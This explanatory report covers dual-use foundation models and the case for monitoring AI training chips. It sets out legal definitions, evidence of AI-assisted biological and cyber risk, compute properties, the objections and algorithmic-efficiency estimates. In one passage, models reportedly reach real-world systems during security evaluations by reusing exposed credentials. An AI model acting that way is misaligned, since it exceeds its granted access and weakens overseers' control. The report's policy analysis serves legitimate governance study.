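# Dual-use foundation models and the case for monitoring the chips that train them

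## What dual-use foundation models are and what monitoring their training hardware means

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are large AI models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Some can help with work that is dangerous if misused, and in 2023 the US government gave these the legal name "dual-use foundation models". Training one of the largest takes thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, so many researchers and some lawmakers propose overseeing the models by tracking the chips.

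### The terms and the legal definition

Researchers at Stanford University coined the term "foundation model" in 2021, and it now appears in law. California's statute on frontier AI, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A spam filter does not meet this definition because it is built for a single task.

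The term "dual use" is older and comes from export control, where it describes goods with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples, all covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting states. With a language model, the same answer can support legitimate research or harmful activity. For example, a toxicologist and a poisoner can ask for the same information in the same words. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) presents a chemistry test that probes this problem, which the company Scale AI built with a US government centre.

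President Biden put the two terms together in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Under section 3(k) of the order, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a dual-use foundation model has five features:

- Its training data are broad.
- It "generally uses self-supervision". The model learns by predicting pieces of its own training data, such as the next word of a text, so nobody has to label the examples by hand.
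- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts. A network that designs proteins and does nothing else falls outside.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

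Anyone with the developer's records can check the data, the training method and the parameter count. Dangerous performance is much harder to establish because it requires testing. The definition also covers models that could easily be modified to perform dangerously. This matters because a little extra training can often undo a developer's efforts to make a model refuse dangerous requests. The order also addresses this problem by counting models even if the developer supplies them with technical safeguards.

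The definition introduces three examples of danger with "such as", so others could also count. A model might substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in many targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation". Only the last of these dangers comes from the model itself rather than its users. In annotations published the same week as the order, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) took the definition to mean highly capable general-purpose models like GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship.

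The definition is based on what a model can do, but the order's reporting duties began at a set amount of computation, 10^26 operations. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes this mismatch, calling the reasoning "effects-motivated" and the trigger "input-oriented". The description is fair, but whether the mismatch is a serious problem depends on how well the amount of computation predicts capability, which has to be measured.

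President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), but researchers still use the term "dual-use foundation model". Five days before the revocation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had issued a second draft of voluntary guidelines with the phrase in their title. It kept taking public comments on the draft until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. A newer order, which Trump signed in June 2026, instead uses the term "covered frontier models" and has agencies identify them through classified tests of cyber capability. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless reads that category as treating advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools.

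### How far the evidence of danger goes

Any such model should be assessed by what it adds. NIST emphasizes "marginal risk", meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what a person could already do with textbooks, search engines and existing software. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern. That is a judgement, and the evidence behind it is much stronger for hacking than for biology.

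Anthropic, a leading developer that makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for help with chemical or biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds and a higher one for novel ones. Its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November the company judged that the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and its assessments do not show what a real person could do with the models' help. They still deserve attention, partly because the admission about the lower threshold was not in the company's commercial interest.

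Language models already outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting, but these tests do not measure whether a beginner can get the right advice from a model and carry it out at the bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. The researchers registered the trial in advance, fixed their statistical plan before they knew who had been in which group, and had independent adjudicators judge the results. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and typically had ten participants or fewer or covered only a short stretch of work.

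The result addresses the barrier for non-experts, in almost the same words as the executive order, and is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 had removed it. But a null result from 153 people is compatible with a modest benefit, and the trial did not study trained biologists, who might get more out of a model. The models in the trial are also well over a year behind those on sale in December 2026, so the finding and Anthropic's later decision about Opus 5.5 can both be right.

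Evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks comes from actual attacks. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were patching vulnerabilities at a surging rate, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber-defence agency, announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, concerns "agentic offensive frameworks", which developers built for authorised security testing and which let an AI model plan and run an intrusion step by step. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in an October breach at the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

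The agency attached large qualifications. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker lacked before. The attacks were noisy and easy to detect, at least for now, and standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. This adds real marginal risk, since a forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes, but it falls some way short of the "powerful offensive cyber operations" in the executive order. The agency's tone has since sharpened. In early December Peter Haigh wrote, in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

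In the November findings, the NCSC attributed the spread of these attacks largely to easily available frameworks, together with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to closed ones. Because those models had already been trained, monitoring training hardware could not have taken them out of the attackers' hands, though it could have given governments earlier notice that such models were coming.

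The evidence for evasion of human control is thinner and odder. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world computer systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Anthropic examined four of its own cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) and judged the behaviour reckless, but found no attempt at concealment. These cases show models going where nobody meant them to go, but without the deception or obfuscation that was the executive order's main concern.

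### Chips, training and the size of a run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes three technical inputs that skilled people combine to make an AI model: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". The inputs can partly substitute for one another. For example, a better algorithm reaches the same capability with less compute, a gain known as algorithmic efficiency.

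Training begins with a network whose parameters, also called weights, hold arbitrary values. The chips run a batch of text through the network, compare its predictions with the actual text, calculate how to change each weight slightly to reduce the error, and make those changes. A large run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times. Developers then refine the model with smaller rounds of training, for instance on human ratings of its answers. During use, called inference, the weights stay fixed and the chips only calculate the model's outputs.

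Weights are numbers stored in a file. At two bytes each, a common format, 70 billion of them take up 140 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that once a model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they have done this.

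In this report, an AI chip is a specialised data-centre processor such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Shavit distinguishes these from gaming processors such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 by the speed of the connections between chips. This speed matters because no single chip can complete a large training run in reasonable time, so the work is divided among a cluster, a group of chips that work as one system and have to keep exchanging results.

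The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored in a binary version of scientific notation. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with FLOP, the amount of work.

An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training. Real runs fall well below the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. With 40% utilisation, and 86,400 seconds in a day, one chip delivers

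10^15 × 0.40 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP per day.

A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs

10^26 ÷ (3.5 × 10^19) ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

or about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 chips for the same period. American and European rules have drawn lines at these two sizes.

The size of a training run determines how many chip-days it needs, so a developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. Doubling the time halves the number of chips, though a single H100 would need some 7,900 years for the run of 10^26 FLOP. Utilisation also affects the number, and at 30% that run would need about 39,000 chips instead of 29,000. Newer chips do more work each, so analysts add up mixed stocks in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 290 chips for 100 days. With the usual eight chips to a server, that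 is some 36 servers, or a single row of racks, which an inspector could easily miss. The run of 10^26 FLOP takes more than 3,600 servers, which an inspector would have trouble missing.

### What there is to monitor

Hardware monitoring covers several activities that differ in what they reveal and in how hard they are. An overseer might want to know:

- **Who owns the chips.** Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips. Keeping it accurate would mean recording resales as well as first sales.
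- **Where they are.** An owner can simply declare this. Location verification means checking the declaration.
- **How much they compute.** Cloud companies and developers can report the compute behind their training runs, or the chips can keep a count.
- **What they compute.** Workload verification tries to establish whether a chip has been training a model or running one, and possibly what sort of model.

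Knowing the kind of computation is the most valuable of these and the most intrusive. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. Ownership records, locations and totals can therefore show that somebody is able to carry out a large run, or has done so, but not what the run is for. An inspector who could examine the run itself might learn whether the training text included code for exploiting software flaws, what share of the training used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), and how the finished model scored on tests of dangerous skills. Companies especially want to keep much of this information from their rivals, and Shavit's design tries to let inspectors check it without seeing the data or the model.

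Schemes also differ in which source of information the overseer trusts. Current compute-based rules rely on figures from developers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds no independent technical means of checking them in any jurisdiction it covers. The proposed alternatives would get some of the evidence from the hardware. With attestation, a chip uses a secret key to sign a message that proves its identity and the software it is running. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in the chip or its firmware, the chip's built-in control software, that reports or restricts the chip's use.

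Reporting and restricting are separate powers, and a government could keep a complete register of chips without forbidding anything. Sastry and colleagues class registries, compute reports and workload monitoring as "visibility". They use "enforcement" for physical limits on linking chips together, remote shut-off, and arrangements that require several parties to consent before a risky run can start. A government could also attach rules to what it learns. Shavit lists rules ranging from a duty to report large runs, through approval in advance, to compulsory safety measures for the finished model. Courts and regulators would then impose penalties through the usual legal process.

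Monitoring can help deter violations even if chips never refuse a command. Shavit assumes a developer that is willing to break a rule, but only if it can still appear to comply. A good chance of detection is enough to deter such a developer. It is not enough to deter one that doesn't mind exposure, such as a hostile state, which is the case for building restrictions into the chip. In practice, monitoring and restriction can overlap, since a chip that stops working unless it regularly reports its location is already enforcing a rule.

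## Why chips are singled out

A government that wants to oversee dual-use foundation models could start with the training data, the algorithms, the researchers, the finished models or the chips. The fullest argument for starting with the chips is a report by Sastry and eighteen other researchers from universities, civil society and industry. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which trains dual-use foundation models. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors, calls suspicion of this connection "healthy" and adds that the co-authors do not necessarily endorse everything in the report.

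The group argues that compute strongly affects what a model can do, and that governments can monitor and restrict compute more easily than any other input to a model. How strongly compute affects capability is an empirical question. The claim about governments rests on four properties of compute.

### Four properties of compute

Compute is detectable because large training runs need conspicuous buildings. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips that Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023. A server with eight chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 servers draw about 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, roughly as much as 20,000 American homes. The owner also needs permits, a large grid connection and a site that can cover several football fields. But most large data centres hold ordinary servers, so a satellite photograph of the building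 may not show whether it is used for training. A determined state could also build underground, at extra cost.

Compute is excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. A cloud company can refuse a customer, cut one off or, as a last resort, unplug the machine. Chips also have finite throughput, so while one developer is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it.

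People can quantify compute by counting chips and measuring each chip's operations per second, memory and speed of communication with neighbouring chips. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so many of the records exist. Talent is harder to measure because the usual metrics, such as citation counts, favour older researchers and vary between fields. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be easily "verified", but this claims too much, since *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates counting operations on the chip itself as still needing research and development.

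Finally, very few companies make AI chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. A register of new chips could therefore start at a few factories, and a rival supplier would be slow to appear because the lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. These market shares are several years old, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still describes the supply chain as extremely concentrated.

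Data and algorithms lack these properties mainly because people can copy them. A collection of text or a training method can sit on any number of computers at once, leaves no trace on a power bill and costs almost nothing to pass on. A company can keep either one secret, but after a publication or a theft, removing the original does not remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues cite the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. They rate the inputs to training, and the trained model that comes out, like this:

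| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are matters of judgement, and some are debatable. A model whose weights are on the internet, for example, has less than "medium" excludability. But compute would probably come first in any reasonable set of ratings.

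### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for compute in governing AI, though they disagree among themselves about which measures are desirable. One use, visibility, covers the registers, reports and workload checks already described. They also want governments to use the information for forecasting, much as climate scientists prepare scenarios, and to ease rivalries between states. During the Cold War, mistaken American estimates of the Soviet missile force created political pressure for a larger American one. Better information about each other's compute might prevent a similar mistake, though they acknowledge it could sometimes intensify a race.

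Allocation means influencing who builds which systems, and when. Governments already do this when they buy supercomputers for universities or subsidise access to compute for public research. They could also favour defensive projects, such as AI for cyberdefence, so that defences are ready before the threats they address. Heim and colleagues mention a more ambitious possibility, in which governments hold a large reserve of compute and release or withhold it to adjust the pace of the whole field.

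Enforcement means responding when somebody breaks a rule. Haydn Belfield, one of Sastry's main co-authors, suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that because the newest AI chips are scarce, governments could require developers to accept oversight before getting large numbers of them. The penalty for refusing would be denial of the chips, not prison. For training runs that need several parties' consent, Sastry and colleagues imagine a cryptographic "start switch". They compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open, and call the idea speculative.

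### The case as five premises

Put in steps, the case for monitoring chips depends on five premises:

1. Dangerous capability needs large training compute.
2. Large training compute needs many AI chips.
3. Governments can count and locate those chips.
4. Inspectors can check how the chips are used without exposing secrets.
5. Control after training is much harder.

If premise 1 fails, someone can train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Sastry and colleagues accept that this can happen with specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what they attribute to models like GPT-4. They therefore recommend compute-based rules mainly for risks from a few very large general models. They also accept that the compute needed for a given capability falls every year, but expect the most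 capable models to remain expensive to train as long as extra compute keeps improving them.

Premise 2 would fail if developers could train large models on ordinary computers, and premise 3 would fail if enough chips disappeared through smuggling or secret stockpiles. For example, if a country had a million H100s and inspectors could account for only 97% of them, the other 30,000 would be enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 100 days.

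Neither premise 3 nor premise 4 is enough without the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that governments can rule out covert, dangerous development if they have accounted for nearly all AI chips and can verify that those chips are being used for something else. Locating every chip would not rule out a forbidden run in a registered data centre, and governments can't test what a chip is computing if they haven't found it.

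Premise 5 is about timing. If it were false, a government could let developers train any model and intervene only when a finished model proved dangerous.

### Why control gets harder after training

The argument for premise 5 begins with Barnett's claim that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few, in a single cluster, to run. If eight chips are enough, a government that missed the training run would have to search for a cluster 1,250 to 12,500 times smaller. Large commercial services would still be easy to find, because serving millions of users takes thousands of chips, but a small group with a stolen copy would need only a few.

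An order to delete the model would not solve the problem, because the developer could obey and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Training spreads many copies of the weights across different chips, and developers save more copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Even the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett doubts that tamper-proof logs of the training run would be enough. Someone might still extract the weights through side channels, such as small variations in a chip's power use, and this would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. He calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

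Sastry and colleagues add that the harm from a model need not be proportional to the number of computers running it. One copy could help design a pathogen or a computer virus that spreads on its own, and it could do so inside the company that trained it, before any release. Barnett is especially worried about models that can automate AI research, because a few copies might find training methods that reduce the compute needed for the next dangerous model.

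Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, draws the opposite conclusion in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argues that a model cannot harm anyone until somebody uses it, so governments should regulate risky uses and hold harmful users liable, as they do with other general-purpose tools. He would also require disclosure when anyone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. Regulating use would work well for a hospital or a bank, because courts can identify and fine them. It would do little about a criminal group abroad with a stolen copy of a model, which is the sort of user Barnett and Sastry have in mind.

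*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how developers now gain capability after training, by letting models reason for longer, sampling many answers or connecting models to tools and memory. In the paper's illustration, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. This weakens premise 1, because training compute is then a poorer measure of what a finished system can do.

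Controlling models during inference remains difficult. Ansari assesses twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules at this stage and finds that fifteen build on technology already in commercial use. But Ansari rates none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, and a user who can retrain the model can remove its built-in safeguards. These ratings are largely one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

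### A shared base for slowing, steering or halting

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, writes about how governments might restrain AI development if they judged it too dangerous. In his plan, states ban training runs above a compute threshold, move all but the smallest clusters into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They also restrict research into more efficient training and let other states check their compliance. People could keep using existing models.

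Most governments do not want to halt AI development today, but Barnett argues that slowing or steering it would require largely the same monitoring infrastructure. A government that wants to slow development has to know how much training is taking place. One that wants to steer it, for example by requiring certain safety techniques, has to know which runs to inspect. And a government that holds back its own companies will want evidence that its rivals are doing the same.

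He says that monitoring matters less to governments willing to accept much lower assurance. Comprehensive monitoring of training runs may have no direct application if the law relies mainly on liability after harm has occurred, or on companies reporting results under their own safety frameworks, because a government can run either system without knowing where the chips are.

Barnett also wants governments to build the monitoring early. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, so he expects clear warnings to come too late. But if the same system can enforce either a modest safety rule or a total ban, citizens have to trust every future government that inherits it, as well as the one that builds it.

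### Surveillance and personal computers

Howard objects that controls on training could not work without surveillance of people's own computers. Graphics processors for games can also train models, and volunteers can pool their machines over the internet, as they have for scientific projects such as Folding@Home. He makes this point in reply to Shavit's remark, which he quotes, that policing people's use of their own computers would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

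Proponents say they want to monitor high-end data-centre AI chips, not personal computers. Sastry and colleagues estimate that these chips made up less than 1% of advanced chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They estimate that renting enough of them for a 10^26 FLOP training run would cost at least $100 million, far more than any individual or university laboratory could afford.

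The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar case in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), which defends Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI jointly. Alexander reports that the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and even that run used AI chips. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

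The evidence so far favours the proponents, but their answer may not hold for long. Alexander concedes that if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, Plan A might have to limit it or require chips to be redesigned so that they could not train AI. Sastry and colleagues would leave personal computers unregulated, and accept that a growing number of risky capabilities will then become achievable on "ungovernable" compute. They hope society will use the larger, governable clusters to prepare defences in time.

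Data centres raise privacy questions of their own, because the companies that rent chips have trade secrets and often hold other people's personal data. Sastry and colleagues warn that careless monitoring of workloads could be disastrous for privacy. Even from compute reports, a regulator would learn who is ahead and what it would cost to catch up, which would make the regulator a target for spies.

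### Concentration of power

Howard's deeper objection is that government licensing of training would give a few companies full access to the most powerful models, while everybody else would get a restricted service such as a chatbot. People inside those companies could study and modify the models and use them to build better ones, so their lead would grow. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries more about the state. In a post collected under *Articles by Adam Thierer*, he warns of an "all-out war on computation" that would exchange a hypothetical risk from AI for a very real one from authoritarian control of computing. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) prefers continuous communication and coordination among countries, developers and professional bodies.

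The concern also applies between countries. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) quotes France's AI Commission, which complained that President Biden's executive order on AI would reinforce American dominance by slowing development elsewhere.

Alexander replies that power is likely to become concentrated anyway. If the race continues, he expects one company to win and then either merge its interests with its government's or fight the government for control. Plan A would hold all developers to the same gradually rising limit and make them publish their training methods, though not their weights. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader. Alexander is less confident, because a less idealistic government could adopt the plan's ban on new open-weight models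 and leave out the parts that spread power.

He also compares Plan A's chip rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections while most people notice nothing. The plan also includes a mechanism that would eventually let either China or the United States halt the chips in a data centre at any time. The comparison fits this mechanism less well than it fits the paperwork, because no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy.

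The objection is more serious if a government acquires a remote off-switch for chips than if it only keeps a register of them. A register gives officials information they might misuse. An off-switch would let them stop a competitor's or critic's work, and would give hackers the same opportunity. Sastry and colleagues share this worry, and say remote control may be justified only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

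### Burdens on harmless users

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, object to restricting people who have done nothing wrong. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they argue that limits on AI companies restrict toolmakers instead of the criminals who misuse the tools, and cut off many legitimate users. They also deny that AI has a physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They say the main techniques are well known, open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and controls would have to become harsher to keep working. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

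In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan adds that holding capabilities back makes the shock more sudden when they finally spread.

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with hardware monitoring less than they first appear to. They call export controls on chips a "modest intervention" and support transparency and auditing for AI companies, but they object to relying on a single chokepoint and to the escalation they expect to follow. Sastry and colleagues answer that some harms, such as a catastrophe or a serious blow to national security, are too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, which justifies acting beforehand. A few months' delay might also give defenders time to prepare. Whether that would justify the drawbacks depends on how long the delay really is, which neither side can settle by argument.

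### The limits that proponents accept

Heim and colleagues call compute governance "a double-edged sword", and the full report recommends five limits on it:

- Leave out small-scale AI computing and chips that are not for AI.
- Use methods that protect privacy. Ideally a regulator would learn only whether a run complied with the rules.
- Keep compute-based controls for harms so large that penalties afterwards would not be enough.
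- Review the thresholds and the lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
- Write safeguards into law, including limits on what regulators can ask for, protection for whistleblowers and review by the courts.

Of these recommendations, the one on privacy depends most on technology that nobody has yet proved at scale. The one on legal safeguards would be worth little in a country without independent courts.

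Existing law may also restrict what a government can do. Bernabei and colleagues, who studied the question at Harvard Law School and favour compute governance, ask who would verify the information and how they would keep it secure. They suggest that chips should record only a few things, such as whether a training run exceeds a threshold, or snapshots of the weights, and never the training data. The snapshots are an odd choice because a full copy of the weights is the model itself, so inspectors would need a way to check a snapshot without being able to read it.

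In 2016, the FBI went to court to make Apple help it get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break in before the court decided the case, so it remained unclear whether the government can force a company to provide that kind of access. A law requiring chipmakers to build in monitoring could raise the question again.

Some state legislators want firmer limits on government's power to restrict computing. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) reports that Montana became the first state to pass a right-to-compute law in 2025. Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) base the right on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government restrictions on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably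 necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for state lawmakers, has almost the same test in its *Right to Compute Act*, which covers algorithms and cryptography as well as hardware.

Montana's law cannot bind Congress. Even in Montana, a reporting rule for the largest clusters might pass the law's test, since preventing a mass-casualty attack is plausibly a compelling interest and the rule would affect only a few companies. A requirement to register every AI chip would be harder to defend as narrowly tailored.

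## How closely training compute tracks dangerous capability

The case for monitoring chips starts from the claims that dangerous capabilities require a large amount of training compute and that this much compute requires many AI chips. Researchers have tested the link between compute and capability mostly with general measures, such as scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning. These results apply to weapons work or hacking only if those skills improve along with general ability.

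### What scaling laws predict

Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs of different sizes. They are the historical reason for using compute as a stand-in for capability. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model's "loss" measures how far off its predictions of the next piece of text are on average. Hoffmann and colleagues published a widely used scaling law in 2022, and *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper, takes it as a starting point:

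L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from the runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The two fractions are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so making the model and the data set ten times larger takes about 100 times the compute and divides the two fractions by 10^α and 10^β.

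A developer can fit the formula to small training runs and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it. But loss is an average over a huge body of text, and the formula does not predict whether a model can plan a chemical synthesis or find a flaw in a web server. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Those skills are closer to the dangers in President Biden's executive order than next-word prediction is.

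### How fast the compute requirement falls

Even where compute predicts capability well, the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 network that recognises objects in photographs, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

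Language models have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats a later model as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has, with both growing exponentially from year to year:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y0))

One estimate, based on models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates: a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a calculation of about threefold from the falling prices of open models.

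Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so no single test covers the whole period. Ho and colleagues therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assume that

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of a model, D_b is the difficulty of a test and α_b reflects how widely the difficulty of its questions varies. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then finds the values that best fit 1,324 actual scores.

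The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

C_m = k log F + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share the same algorithms and data but differ in size. The average was 0.168. They then worked out b for the most capable models of each period and found that it rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly saving in compute of

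e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

On the same scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so better methods would have produced more than half of that gain without extra compute.

The weak point is k, which is estimated from four models per generation. The first two Llama generations give savings of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from no saving to fiftyfold a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it.

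A different method gives a much higher estimate of progress. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, where Barnett works, tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach each level of capability. From 2023 to 2025, with post-training included, the median decline in that compute was sixteenfold a year. Weighting some capability levels more than others, a subjective choice, raised the estimate to about sixtyfold. The post forecast a decline of about twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to two hundredfold. Barnett uses 3 and 60 as the ends of his range.

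The catch-up rate matters for hardware monitoring because it concerns how soon a smaller developer can repeat what a leading company has already done. Take a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, or about 29,000 H100s for 100 days. At sixfold a year, the same capability would take

10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP after one year,

10^26 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP after two, and

10^26 ÷ 6³ ≈ 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP after three.

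By then about 130 H100s could complete the training run in 100 days. They would fit in 17 servers, and renting them would cost roughly half a million dollars if 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, Sastry and colleagues' low-end estimate. The table shows how many H100s a 100-day run would need at other rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
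| 3-fold | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,100 |
| 6-fold | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 | 130 |
| 20-fold | 29,000 | 1,400 | 72 | 4 |
| 60-fold | 29,000 | 480 | 8 | fewer than 1 |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year, inspectors would still be looking for more than a thousand chips after three years, whereas if it falls sixtyfold a year, a single server would be enough after two. A government cannot tell from the published estimates which rate to prepare for.

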